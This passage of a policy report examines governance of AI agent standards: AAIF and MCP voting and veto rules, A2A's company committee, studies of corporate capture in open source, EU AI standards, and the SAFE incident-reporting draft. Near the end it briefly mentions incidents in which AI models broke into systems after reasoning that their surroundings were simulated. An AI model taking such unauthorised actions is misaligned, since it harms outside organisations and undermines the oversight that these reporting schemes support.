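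The groups are probably the cheapest way for someone with a proposal on oversight to take part in AAIF. A company with fewer than 100 employees can join as a Silver member for $5,000, or $10,000 if it is new to the Linux Foundation, and may then chair a group. MCP's maintainers can ignore a proposal from the Identity & Trust group, but a well-argued one might persuade them, since they would otherwise have to do the work themselves.

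### MCP's maintainers and their employers

At least formally, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives individuals priority over companies. Its governance page reserves no seats for companies. Membership belongs to the individual, has no time limit and continues if that person changes jobs. *Model Context Protocol Governance* (Soria Parra, 2025), the proposal that created these rules, gave three reasons for them: to put the protocol's integrity ahead of corporate interests, prevent capture by any single organisation, and maintain continuity when people move.

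MCP had two Lead Maintainers and six other Core Maintainers in early December 2026. Its governance page lists their names but not their employers, so the employers below come from the April announcement on the Model Context Protocol blog, from Nalley and from AAIF's board page.

| Maintainer | Role | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| David Soria Parra | Lead | Anthropic |
| Den Delimarsky | Lead | Anthropic |
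| Paul Carleton | Core | Anthropic |
| Clare Liguori | Core | Amazon Web Services |
| Nick Cooper | Core | OpenAI |
| Peter Alexander, Caitie McCaffrey, Kurtis Van Gent | Core | not stated in these sources |

MCP has had three Lead Maintainers since it adopted formal rules: Soria Parra, co-inventor Justin Spahr-Summers, and Delimarsky. Spahr-Summers has since stepped back. Delimarsky, who previously worked at Microsoft, was at Anthropic when he became a Lead in April 2026. Soria Parra wrote in the announcement that the governance rules were meant to stop any one person from becoming a bottleneck. A second Lead helps with that, but both Leads come from Anthropic.

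### Who can block what in MCP

The Lead Maintainers belong to the Core Maintainer group, so eight people can vote. The group meets every two weeks to vote on proposals, including changes to the specification.

| Decision | Who must agree | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Change the specification | the Core Maintainers, by vote | the Lead Maintainers, by veto |
| Overrule a maintainer of one component | 5 of the 8 Core Maintainers | any 4 Core Maintainers, or a Lead veto |
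| Appoint or remove a Core Maintainer | the Lead Maintainers | the Lead Maintainers |
| Amend the governance rules | a Lead Maintainer as proposer, 6 of the 8 Core Maintainers, and LF Projects, LLC | any 3 Core Maintainers, or LF Projects, LLC |

Amendments to MCP's governance rules need the consent of LF Projects, LLC, the Linux Foundation company that serves as MCP's legal home. This is a real outside check, but the page doesn't require the company's approval for technical changes. It also gives AAIF's board and Technical Committee no role in either kind of change.

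If six Core Maintainers voted for the bank's approval rule and the two Leads opposed it, the Leads could veto it. Under the rules, Leads should state their reasoning publicly, but the governance page has no procedure for overriding them. It also doesn't specify whether one Lead can veto a change that the other supports. The six could not change the veto rule on their own, because only a Lead can propose an amendment.

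As long as Anthropic employs both Leads, its staff can stop any change to MCP. They have less power to pass one. Amending the governance rules takes six votes, so the three people known to work for Anthropic would need three more. Liguori and Cooper could block an amendment if one of the three maintainers whose employers the sources don't name joined them. Amendments also require a written text, at least five days for comments and a recorded vote.

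This protection is weaker than it looks, though, because the Leads appoint and remove the Core Maintainers. Two Leads could replace the Core Maintainers who disagreed with them and then hold the vote. There's no sign that they have done this or want to, but the two-thirds rule wouldn't stop them. The restraints are the harm to their reputation and the risk that contributors would take the specification elsewhere and develop a rival version.

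Individual membership has a similar weakness. An employer can't simply replace a maintainer who disagrees with it, but no rule limits how many maintainers can work for the same company, so a company can gain another by hiring one. Maintainers also get their salary, colleagues and daily problems from their employer, regardless of any rules about independence.

The Core Maintainers, who decide whether MCP requires a person's approval, meet less openly than AAIF's Technical Committee, which admits projects. MCP's governance rules don't guarantee that outsiders can watch the Core Maintainers meet, and they allow private channels for some communications. Maintainers must record their decisions and the supporting discussion on a shared chat server, and notes on proposals "should" be public.

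### A2A gives eight companies one vote each

The Agent2Agent (A2A) project uses the opposite design. A March 2026 copy of its governance document gives Google, Microsoft, Cisco, Amazon Web Services, Salesforce, ServiceNow, SAP and IBM one seat each on a steering committee. Each company appoints one employee and can replace that person at any time. Seven of the companies were involved when the project began, according to Surapaneni and colleagues. IBM, the eighth, had a competing protocol that merged into A2A in August 2025.

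The committee aims for consensus and votes when it can't reach it. With everyone present, a proposal needs five votes to pass, so it takes four companies to block one. But a meeting needs only four members to be valid, and at a meeting that small, three companies can pass most decisions. Electronic votes always require five in favor. Under the rules, meetings are meant to be open to the public, and the project posts recordings.

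A2A is much better protected than MCP against control by a single company, because Google, which created A2A, has only one of its eight votes, while employees of Anthropic, which created MCP, hold the veto there. But A2A is more exposed to control by a group of companies, because large software and cloud businesses hold every vote, and a representative who put the public ahead of their employer could lose the seat the same day.

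A2A's arrangement was meant to be temporary. The committee must choose a long-term way of filling its seats, such as elections, to take effect 18 months after the project began or on another date it sets. Counting from the launch on 23 June 2025, 18 months would end on 23 December 2026. The Agentic AI Foundation's August announcement that A2A was joining it mentions no change to the committee. The choice is a rare chance to ask for a seat for somebody outside the industry, although the eight companies will decide.

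### One company, or a bloc of incumbents?

Defenders of these arrangements can point out that no company has more than one of the eight votes on AAIF's Technical Committee, and that companies outside the Platinum tier chair all seven working groups. MCP's Core Maintainers include people from Amazon and OpenAI, which compete with Anthropic. Anyone can watch the Technical Committee, and anyone can propose a change to MCP. Nalley was president of the Apache Software Foundation, a charity, for four years before he chaired AAIF.

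Nalley's main example of neutral governance at work is MCP Apps, an extension that lets tools show charts and forms inside a conversation. OpenAI and Anthropic developed it together, and he credits MCP's donation to AAIF with making this possible. That is doubtful, because MCP Apps launched on 26 January 2026, only 48 days after the donation, and built on software that OpenAI and independent developers already had. The two companies' engineers had also worked together on MCP long before the donation. The project does show that two competitors can agree on a design, and the extension worked in ChatGPT, Claude, goose and Visual Studio Code.

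The critical view is that AAIF is a trade bloc, in which incumbents set rules that suit them and let everyone else contribute without a vote. The membership table is strong evidence for this, as is the closed Platinum tier, which keeps out even a company that could easily afford the dues. AAIF also recruits members partly by offering to present their perspective to policymakers, as in Pineda's post. This is ordinary work for a trade association but doesn't fit well with the image of a neutral engineering body. AAIF's executive director came from Google and its chief technology officer from Block, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's staff page, but this is much weaker evidence, since people with the right experience mostly come from such companies.

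A narrower charge is that the bloc is American. All eight Platinum members are US companies, and so are all eight companies on A2A's committee except SAP. AAIF also admits Chinese companies, and Huawei, Lenovo, Alibaba and Ant Group have joined as Gold members. But they can get onto its board only by winning the shared seat, which Shopify, a Canadian company, held in July.

It is less clear whether the incumbents would act together. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic compete to sell AI to the same customers, while Bloomberg mostly buys and uses it. They all share an interest in avoiding requirements that are expensive to meet, but banks want some of those requirements for their own protection. Mazin Gilbert, AAIF's executive director, said in October that its new members were asking how to verify an agent's actions and who is accountable for them. JPMorgan Chase co-chairs the working group on governance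 and risk, and might well support a rule requiring agents to keep proper records. But no bank has a vote on AAIF's Technical Committee or A2A's steering committee, and none of the MCP maintainers with a known employer works for a bank.

The organisations that would speak for the public have the least formal power. TechIntelPro's *Agentic AI Foundation expands to 190 member organizations* reports that Consumer Reports, several universities and the US Army joined as Associates. Mozilla and NIST, the US standards agency, followed in October. None of them has a vote. Non-profits can apparently pay for one, since the Gates Foundation joined as a Gold member in the same round as Consumer Reports and can now nominate a candidate for the shared board seat. Few AI safety organisations could spend $200,000 on a Gold membership.

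The Linux Foundation already hosts a body with a broader technical committee, the Post-Quantum Cryptography Alliance (PQCA), which develops encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. PQCA's *TAC Charter* gives the top tier of members at most seven seats. One more seat goes to an academic or researcher, and others go to people chosen by the projects. If AAIF copied this and gave each of its ten projects a seat, companies' direct appointees would go from holding all eight seats to holding seven of eighteen. The balance of power might shift less than those numbers suggest, because at least six of the ten projects came from Platinum members and might well send those companies' engineers.

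## How to test for corporate capture, and what earlier projects show

Dues, seats and vetoes show which companies could bend an agent standard towards their own interests, but not whether any company has done so. For example, Anthropic employs both people who can veto changes to MCP, but they may use that power only to keep out bad designs. Testing for capture requires a definition of it and evidence about how companies behave inside shared projects.

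### Influence and capture

A participant has influence if it changes the outcome. Any company that sends good engineers to a project will have some influence, and the project benefits from it. Capture is narrower. A standard-setting process is captured if it serves its dominant participants where their interests conflict with its stated purpose.

Suppose engineers from a company that sells agents write the rule for how an MCP server reports an error. They have influenced the standard, but nobody loses, because everyone wants to understand errors. Now suppose they reject a rule that a person must approve every deletion, because the extra clicks would make their product look slow. That would be capture if MCP's purpose includes keeping users in control. But they might also reject the rule because they think people will click "yes" without reading, and the recorded vote would look the same.

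The definition also depends on what the purpose is. AAIF's public-interest aim fits almost any decision, so it gives critics little basis for holding the foundation to account. The reasons behind MCP's governance rules are more useful because they include putting the protocol's integrity ahead of corporate interests.

An outsider can look for four kinds of evidence, each of which may also have an innocent explanation.

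| Test | Warning sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of contributions | One company, or a few with the same interests, write most of the text and code | Nobody else was willing to do the work |
| Control of final decisions | One company's staff can block or reverse a decision alone | Somebody has to settle disputes |
| Outcomes of conflicts | Sponsors usually win when their interests and the stated purpose diverge | The losing proposals were technically poor |
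| Scope | Topics that would cost sponsors money stay outside the standard | Small standards are easier to implement |

The outcomes of conflicts between a sponsor's interests and the public's matter most when testing for capture, because contribution shares and vetoes only show that a company had the opportunity to capture a project. Researchers have mostly studied contribution shares, which are easier to measure. Code archives record the author and date of every commit (a submitted set of code changes), but nobody keeps a list of these conflicts.

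### One company, most of the code

Much of this research concerns OpenStack, open-source software for running cloud services. A foundation hosts it, which makes it a closer comparison for MCP than a project that one company owns. In *Corporate dominance in open source ecosystems*, Zhang, Stol and colleagues (2022) used a measure from economics to track how often a single company dominated one of OpenStack's code repositories across successive versions. They found such dominance in over 73% of the repositories. In each version, about 25% of the companies dominated at least one.

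Two of the same researchers helped write a companion article, *Commercial Participation in OpenStack* (Zhang, He and Zhou, 2022), which gives a simpler definition. It counts a company as dominating a project when the company makes more than half of the commits, and suggests that communities treat 50% as an alarm line. The article calls this an empirical value, so passing it doesn't mark a sudden change. Between OpenStack's launch and August 2018, 490 companies took part across 18 versions, and company employees made about 90% of the commits in an average release. Because volunteers were already few, the 73% figure mostly reflects how companies divided the work among themselves.

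The dominance study sorts domination by a company into five patterns: early incubation (while the project is young), full-time hosting (throughout its life), growing domination, occasional domination, and last remaining (because everyone else has left). You can't tell these patterns apart from a single month's count. Anthropic probably wrote most of MCP in early 2025, which would be unremarkable because it had just released the protocol. The same share two years later would deserve more attention.

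Domination was also associated with a significantly lower chance of project survival. The companion article suggests how domination could cause a project to fail. More than half of the 34 OpenStack developers who answered its survey believed that fewer other companies take part when one company dominates. One wrote that minor players worry about being "free labor" for the main sponsor. If the sponsor then leaves, nobody remains to continue the project. Rackspace, a cloud company, launched an OpenStack networking project called Quark in the seventh version, and the project has been inactive since Rackspace withdrew in the fifteenth.

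But the correlation could also arise without any such effect. A component that only one company needs will have one company behind it, and will probably be abandoned early for the same reason. In the last-remaining pattern, interest presumably declines first and causes the domination.

The link to safety is even weaker, because survival here means only that people keep working on the code. A project can survive for decades with rules that benefit its sponsor and harm the public, and for a protocol that other companies can't easily leave, this is more worrying than abandonment. An abandoned project is a safety problem mainly when products still contain its code and nobody is fixing the security holes. A low survival rate among dominated projects is therefore a reason to ask who would maintain MCP if Anthropic lost interest, but it isn't evidence of whether Anthropic's engineers would accept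 an approval rule that hurt sales.

### Companies that leave

Companies often leave shared projects. *Turnover of Companies in OpenStack* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) used commit records from 18 OpenStack versions and found that about 12% of the companies in each version had left by the next. In later versions more companies left than joined. The companies that left had worked on a similar range of repositories to those that stayed, but less intensively.

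The researchers also asked developers why their employers had withdrawn. Developers gave reasons related to the company, the community, the individual developer or the project itself. Company reasons were the most common: the company had either achieved what it wanted from OpenStack or given up. In the companion article, a developer at one firm said its attempt to build a public cloud had failed. That article covers more of the decline, from 222 contributing companies in the 14th version to 86 in the 24th.

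If light contributors leave a project first, the heaviest contributor's share of contributions rises even if it does nothing different. AAIF's members joined during a boom in agents, and many may lose interest once their products work or fail. If Anthropic's or Google's share jumped after those members left, the standard would be more exposed to capture, but the jump would not be evidence that either company had tried to capture it.

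### Three AI projects under their original owners

Osborne, Ye and colleagues (2024) provide the best comparison for AI software in *Characterising Open Source Co-opetition in Company-Hosted Open Source Software Projects*, which covers three projects while single companies still owned them: Meta's PyTorch, Google's competing TensorFlow, and Transformers, a library from the start-up Hugging Face for downloading and adapting AI models. They collected every commit up to 12 September 2022, the day Meta gave up ownership of PyTorch. They removed automated accounts, which had made 28% of TensorFlow's commits, and identified each remaining author's employer from email addresses, profiles and web searches.

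| Project | Owner | Owner's share of contributors | Share of commits | Share of lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | Meta | 61% | 84% | 84% |
| TensorFlow | Google | 48% | 85% | 34% |
| Transformers | Hugging Face | 32% | 91% | 94% |

Google made 85% of the commits to TensorFlow but wrote only about a third of the lines of code. Under the 50% rule, it dominated the project by commits but not by lines. Anyone testing for domination can therefore pick the measure that gives the result they want, so they should have to say in advance which one they will use.

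Employment records also don't show all of a company's influence. After Meta, the largest contributor to PyTorch was QuanSight, a consultancy that Meta paid to work on it. Counting contributions by employer would make QuanSight look independent of Meta, but a QuanSight developer told the researchers that an observer who didn't know who worked for which company would assume they were all one team.

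The study includes only ten interviews with developers from outside the owning companies, from 350 invitations, but they cover activity that commit logs don't record. One engineer described private meetings, held every two weeks, where engineers from one hardware company discussed upcoming releases and priorities with PyTorch's maintainers. The same engineer found it hard to contribute to other chip makers' proposals because they referred to secret product information, and said that much of what went on "you will just not know as an outsider". Such meetings may be a sensible way to protect trade secrets, but they also mean that a public vote can come after the real decision has been made.

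Hugging Face exercised control over a final decision when it changed the licence of another of its projects, text-generation-inference, from permissive to restrictive without consulting contributors. Several companies copied the earlier version and kept developing it, and one interviewee's start-up stopped contributing to Hugging Face's projects. The interviewee said that this "would never have happened at a foundation project".

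That is probably right about licences, but a foundation doesn't stop one company from doing most of the work. Osborne and colleagues cite earlier research which found that IBM still dominated projects in the Eclipse family of programming tools long after setting up the Eclipse Foundation. In OpenStack, 10% of the companies made 80% of the commits.

### PyTorch before and after its donation

PyTorch is a rare project that can be studied under both corporate and foundation ownership. Meta gave it to the Linux Foundation in September 2022. Because PyTorch was already open source, everyone kept the same right to use the code, and the transfer changed only who controlled the project's future. The announcement also surprised outsiders, so they are less likely to have changed their behaviour in advance.

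*Igniting Innovation* (Yue and Nagle, 2025) followed 4,138 contributors from April 2020 to September 2023. It used difference-in-differences, which compares one group's change after an event with another group's change over the same period. Participation by outside companies rose by about 25% and stayed higher, entirely because of the chip makers that had the most to fear from Meta's control. Meta's own participation rose at first and then dropped sharply, so the total number of contributors increased only a little. The result for chip makers held when contributors to TensorFlow, which stayed with Google, were added as a further comparison.

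The 25% rise began from a small base. The 964 contributors the study identified at 72 outside companies made only 7% of commits over the whole period, while Meta's staff made over 70%. Such counts can also vary widely between studies. Yue and Nagle put Meta's share of PyTorch's contributors at 34%, while Osborne and colleagues put it at 61%. The periods differ, and Osborne and colleagues left out people with fewer than five commits, which probably explains much of the gap.

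The donation's effect inside the project is less clear. Meta (2022) promised that the move would not change PyTorch's "separate technical governance structure". The new foundation's board, as Osborne describes it, had representatives from nine companies, including the chip makers AMD, Intel and Nvidia. It paid for hosting and events and influenced strategy, while the project kept its existing technical arrangements. Chip makers therefore invested more even though Meta had announced no change in who accepted or rejected code. They may have valued a board seat, or knowing that Meta could no longer close the project or change its licence.

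MCP's maintainers also kept their roles when Anthropic donated the project. PyTorch's experience suggests that such a donation can attract companies that depend on the project, but it doesn't show that those companies gain control over its decisions. Neither Yue and Nagle nor Osborne and colleagues measured the outcomes that matter most for capture, such as whether the software became safer or whether Meta ever lost an argument it cared about.

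### What an open protocol leaves closed

*Protocols and Power*, a policy brief for the Social Science Research Council (Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025), argues in the case of MCP that a company may not need to capture a protocol if its market power lies elsewhere. The brief supports the protocol but criticizes what lies on either side of it.

The argument begins with AI models becoming interchangeable. When customers can swap one model for another, companies compete on context instead, which means the conversations, files and learned preferences that make an assistant useful to a particular person. Each conversation improves the results, better results attract more users, and a user who leaves loses months of accumulated context. MCP weakens this lock-in because any AI application can connect to any MCP server. But two things limit how far it can do so:

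- A server can offer only what the owner of the underlying service exposes through its programming interface, or API.
- An AI application can keep its own memory of the user to itself.

The brief gives examples of both. Slack's owner, Salesforce, limited the access of Glean, a company that searches across workplace software, while launching a competing product. Reddit, Twitter and Meta had closed their interfaces or started charging for them. As of August 2025, OpenAI gave other developers no way to fetch a user's ChatGPT memories, even if the user agreed. Anthropic temporarily cut off the coding tool Windsurf's direct access to Claude when OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. MCP did not prevent this, because the protocol covers tools and data and gives nobody a right to use a model.

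Moure and colleagues also point to the web and email. Both run on open protocols, yet Google came to dominate browsers and email. They accept that Google did this partly by offering a better product, which weakens the example as evidence of abuse. The comparison still supports their main claim that interoperability alone doesn't guarantee a competitive market.

Whether this amounts to capture depends on why memory is missing from the standard. MCP could technically support it, since an AI application can act as a server and offer its memory to others. Memory servers already existed in 2025, but each worked differently. The brief proposes a common profile that would set the format, consent rules and security requirements. The profile could be missing because companies wanted to keep their users locked in, or equally because the idea was new and nobody had written the proposal. If somebody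 submitted a good proposal and the maintainers declared it out of scope, their reasons would help show which explanation is right.

Closed memory affects oversight as well as competition. Moure and colleagues argue that users should be able to move their context, including logs of tool calls. If those logs stay inside the host application, an employer or investigator who wants to reconstruct what an agent did has to ask the company that made the agent. A portable format would help, particularly since the brief proposes that the standard itself prescribe audit requirements.

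The brief also recommends that large platforms give authorised AI applications write access, so that they can send email and change customer records on a user's behalf. This would help small competitors, but it would also increase the number of agents that can do damage. To limit that risk, the brief proposes accrediting developers and granting only narrow permissions that expire. Europe made banks open their systems to licensed payment companies in this way, and the brief treats that as proof that the approach can work. Bank data is far more uniform than everything an agent might access, as the brief acknowledges, so the precedent is encouraging but not conclusive.

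### Formal standards bodies as a baseline

Companies hold every seat on AAIF's Technical Committee and on A2A's steering committee. A fair assessment compares these committees with the bodies that would otherwise write the rules. The most relevant is JTC 21, the committee in which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write standards for the EU's AI Act. Once the European Commission approves such a standard and publishes a reference to it, a company that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the law.

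Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) is the best-known attempt to count who sits on the committee. CEN and CENELEC publish no list of participants, so the campaign group searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee and found 143. Corporations employed 54 of them and consultancies 24, together 55% of the sample. Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society. The sample leaves out members who don't mention their role on LinkedIn, and it relies on people describing themselves accurately.

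Headcounts may understate the influence of large companies, which can join the national standards body of every country where they have an office. One anonymous expert recalled hearing people from seven countries make the same point in a meeting, then realising that "they all have the same line manager". At least three national delegations regularly had a Microsoft employee as their head. An officer of one national committee said that about twenty people really follow the work and at most five write the standards. These claims come from insiders whom a critical organisation chose to interview, but at least Microsoft's role in Ireland's delegation was public.

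In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the European Commission agreed that industry supplied the majority of participants, called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards, and put the full membership at more than 200 experts. By February 2026 its description had changed. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, it cited a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts.

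Both counts could be roughly right. Corporate Europe Observatory grouped consultants with corporations, but some consultants might describe themselves as independent. The questionnaire's results are on the standards bodies' private platform, so outsiders can't check how many people answered or how they classified themselves. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it holds no official data on the members' employers.

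The European Ombudsman's inquiry began with a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory. In April 2026, she acknowledged the Commission's efforts on inclusion but wrote that access to agendas, minutes and membership remained a problem (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). She closed the case on 25 November without finding maladministration (European Ombudsman, 2026). Two days later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026) announced her request that the Commission be more open. The decision clears the Commission of breaching its duties, but that does not establish that the committee was balanced.

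#### A conflict that industry lost

The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing an organisation's AI systems, is more informative than the headcounts. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. According to an expert who worked on both committees, large US technology companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to adopt the existing ISO text to meet this requirement. A Microsoft employee edited both that text and the European item.

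The interests conflicted over the meaning of "risk". In the ISO standard it means risk to the organisation, while the AI Act covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Under the ISO meaning, a company might have weighed harm to the public against its own lost profits. JTC 21 eventually agreed to review the text line by line and diverge from it where necessary, and the Commission ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for the AI Act's requirement.

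In this case, companies had influence through their numbers, their experience and the editor, but they still didn't get the standard they reportedly wanted when interests conflicted. The dispute delayed the work by more than a year, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, and some of its interviewees suspected that delay was the aim. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it was worried about the late standards.

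The European committee had to satisfy a law with a defined purpose, and an outside authority could refuse its work. MCP's technical content is subject to neither constraint. If its maintainers adopted a convenient definition of risk, nobody would have the job of checking it against a statute. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* reports that the academics Karen Yeung and Shaw want the Commission itself to preside over the rules for politically contested digital products, through what EU law calls common specifications. In February the Commission had no plans to do this for AI, although it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

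The foundations are in some ways more transparent than JTC 21. Anyone can read MCP's specification and the proposals to change it, whereas JTC 21's participants aren't allowed to reveal who else attended, and one non-profit's expert needed nine months to get access to documents. But the EU funds groups that represent consumers, workers, small firms and the environment, while AAIF's free membership doesn't pay anyone's salary. The consumer group, ANEC, receives an average of €1.37 million a year for all its standards work. These groups have no vote in JTC 21, much like AAIF's Associates, but the small-business group chairs the working group on risk and quality management, and ANEC has experts in every working group.

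### What to measure for MCP and A2A now

Both protocols have enough public records for a decent study today. Osborne and colleagues' method would apply directly, although identifying employers is slow. Their automated labels were right for 92% of TensorFlow's commits but only 40% of Transformers', and finding one person's employer by hand took up to ten minutes. At that rate, checking all of MCP's 2,500 or more contributors could take over 400 hours. A study could reduce this by starting with people who have made at least five commits. It would also need a rule for code that AI agents wrote under an engineer's name.

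For a standard, the text of the specification matters more than the amount of code. Changing SHOULD to MUST in one sentence can affect every product that implements the standard, while a thousand commits to a software development kit may only fix bugs. So the study should count Specification Enhancement Proposals separately from commits, grouped by the employers of the people who wrote, sponsored and objected to each one. It should also report the combined share of AAIF's eight Platinum members. If eight companies each wrote 12% of a specification, none would come near the 50% alarm line, but together they would have written 96%.

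The Leads' veto in MCP and the eight company votes in A2A already partly show who controls final decisions. A record of how often anyone uses these powers would be a useful addition. Vetoes may be rare because people withdraw a proposal once they learn that a Lead dislikes it, so the count should also include proposals that lapsed after a maintainer's comment.

To test outcomes, researchers should choose the conflicts before they look up who won. Some candidates are:

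- mandatory approval before an agent deletes something
- logs that a customer can take to another supplier
- a stop command that every host application must obey
- safer defaults that break existing products, as in the dispute over how MCP launches programs on a user's own machine.

Most proposals to any standard fail, so a failure rate means little without a comparison. The researchers could match each candidate with a proposal of similar technical difficulty that sponsors wanted, and compare how long each took, what reasons the maintainers gave, and whether the result was a requirement (MUST) or a recommendation (SHOULD). With perhaps a dozen pairs, only a lopsided result would be convincing.

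Refusals on grounds of scope should likewise be compared with what the project has already accepted. MCP's maintainers can reasonably argue that the host application should decide what the user sees, but MCP Apps already gives tools an official way to show users charts and forms. If the maintainers refused a similar extension for approval screens as out of scope, they would have to explain the difference.

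Ideally, the people who do this work would have no financial tie to the foundations. Osborne has such a tie, and so does Nagle, whose laboratory receives funding from the Linux Foundation and GitHub. Both researchers disclosed their ties, and their findings are hardly flattering to sponsors. But a study of whether AAIF's largest members had captured its main protocol would be easier to believe, whatever it found, if it had independent funding.

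## Competing standards or one shared weak point

Even if no company captures them, standards for agents can fail people in two opposite ways. One is fragmentation, where several incompatible standards cover the same function and none is widely adopted. The other is concentration, where nearly everyone depends on one standard, or on one piece of code, so a single flaw affects them all.

Suppose a company's agent has passed work to agents at three suppliers, and the company's security team wants to stop all of it. If each supplier expects a different stop command, the team may halt one agent and miss the other two. If all three suppliers run the same code to obey the same command, one bug could leave every agent running.

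An oversight function faces fragmentation if no single product could satisfy the rival standards at the same time. Incompatible formats for an agent's identity cause fragmentation because they leave servers unable to recognise some of the agents that contact them, whereas overlapping checklists on agent security only give developers some extra reading. Concentration depends on how many separately written programs carry most of the traffic and how quickly a fix would reach them. A function can face both risks, for instance when two rival standards each have only one implementation.

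### Who is writing the rules in late 2026

The largest newcomer is the Open Secure AI Alliance. Nvidia launched it on 27 July 2026 with roughly two dozen members, and SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) put the total at more than 120 eight days later. In September, the Linux Foundation announced that it was taking over the alliance. According to Campus Technology's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026), the alliance covers agents' identity, permissions and isolation as well as models.

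The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), part of the standards consortium OASIS Open, mostly writes advice about protocols that other bodies own. CoSAI (2026) lists papers on MCP security and on agents' identity and access among its recent work, with a second version of the MCP guidance to follow. OWASP, a non-profit community known for its lists of common flaws in web software, does similar work. An unsigned overview titled *OWASP* dates the community's list of the top ten risks for agents to December 2025 and its guide to building MCP servers to February 2026.

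Two long-established internet bodies are also involved. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) wrote OAuth, the login standard that MCP uses, and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) writes standards for the web. In the table below, an asterisk marks a function that at least three of the bodies cover.

| Body | Main backers | Functions covered | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAIF (Linux Foundation) | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others | identity\*, limits\*, approval, records\*, interruption in part | ten projects, with MCP in wide use |
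| Open Secure AI Alliance (Linux Foundation) | Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Red Hat and others | identity\*, limits\*, approval, records\*, interruption | tools from members; SAFE guidelines in draft |
| Akrites (Linux Foundation) | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others | none directly; repairs flaws in open-source software | launched June 2026 |
| CoSAI (OASIS Open) | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and others | identity\*, limits\*, records\* | published guidance |
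| OWASP | volunteer security specialists | identity\*, limits\* | published guidance |
| IETF | individual engineers, many from large companies | identity\*, limits\* | OAuth finished; proposals specific to agents in draft |
| W3C | member organisations | identity\* | a community group, whose reports are not W3C standards |
| AI Trust and Security Consortium | the company Trust3 AI announced it | business use of AI in general | launched August 2026 |
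| China's national standards | state standards bodies | security of generative AI services, not agents in particular | GB/T 45654 in force since November 2025 |

Six bodies work on identity, more than on any other function, but they compete less than one would expect from that number. OWASP and the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that writes security guidance, recently joined CoSAI's technical steering committee. The Agent Name Service, a proposed directory of verified agents, exists as both an OWASP paper and an IETF draft. Many companies also fund more than one of these bodies. Cisco's *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI)* lists five of AAIF's eight top-tier members among CoSAI's founders: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

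The consortium calls itself independent and peer-governed, but a single vendor, Trust3 AI, issued its launch announcement, *AI Trust and Security Consortium (AITSC) Launches to Set Peer-Defined Standards* (2026). Because the consortium is new and has no widely used protocol, it will probably add more guidance to read without splitting the market. A separate Chinese protocol would matter much more, though Huawei already uses A2A on its phones and Alibaba has contributed a project to AAIF.

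Far fewer organisations are writing standards for interrupting agents. The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* describes a planned layer of defence for containment and recovery, which includes stopping an agent and removing its access. A2A has a message for cancelling a task, but no AAIF working group is responsible for working out how to stop an agent.

### An attempt to coordinate the advice

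Standards writers consider the overlap a problem. On 21 April 2026, representatives of OWASP, CoSAI, NIST and several other organisations met near Washington and formed MOSAIC (Multi-Organization Secure AI Coordination). SANS Institute's *Global AI Security Standard Organizations Gather Under MOSAIC to Reduce Fragmentation* (2026) describes a practitioner who opens ten respected documents and finds ten definitions of "AI risk". MOSAIC's first tasks include agreeing on what "safety", "security" and "risk" mean.

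The announcement also links fragmented guidance to real incidents, but its evidence is weak. It cites a survey in which 27% of organisations reported breaches connected to gaps in their teams' skills. Contradictory documents may have contributed to those gaps, but the result doesn't show that they did.

MOSAIC says its eight founding initiatives each remain independent. They can agree on vocabulary and map one checklist onto another, but none of them owns MCP or A2A, so they can't settle a disagreement about what an agent's software must do. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank et al., 2025) describes why rule-writers keep adding rules. A new rule that differs from existing ones may improve on them but makes the overall set of rules more complicated, while a copy keeps things simple but entrenches any flaws in the original.

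### SAFE and the crowd of incident reports

The alliance's first proposed standard is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a scheme for reporting incidents and near misses. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat led the draft, which the alliance opened for comment on 4 August 2026. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) set out what a member would have to do after an incident:

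1. notify affected organisations as soon as possible
2. send SAFE a confidential report within four business days
3. publish a preliminary factual report within 30 days, when appropriate
4. provide an update on repairs within 90 days.

Members would also preserve the evidence, including prompts, tool calls, permissions and credentials. SAFE is therefore partly a record-keeping standard, because companies can only preserve this information if their agents log it.

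One clause in the draft bears directly on Anthropic's break-ins, in which the models had reasoned that the internet around them was simulated. Such a belief may help explain an incident, but the member must still report it, regardless of intent. This is sensible, because an outside company with a leaked password has the same problem whatever the model believed.

The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) compares the scheme to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential reports from pilots and others. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because pilots who report an unintentional violation to NASA gain some protection from the aviation regulator's penalties, and the Linux Foundation cannot offer such protection. SAFE's proposal puts learning ahead of blame and enforcement, so its "duty" to report would depend on members' willingness to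 keep their promise to do so.

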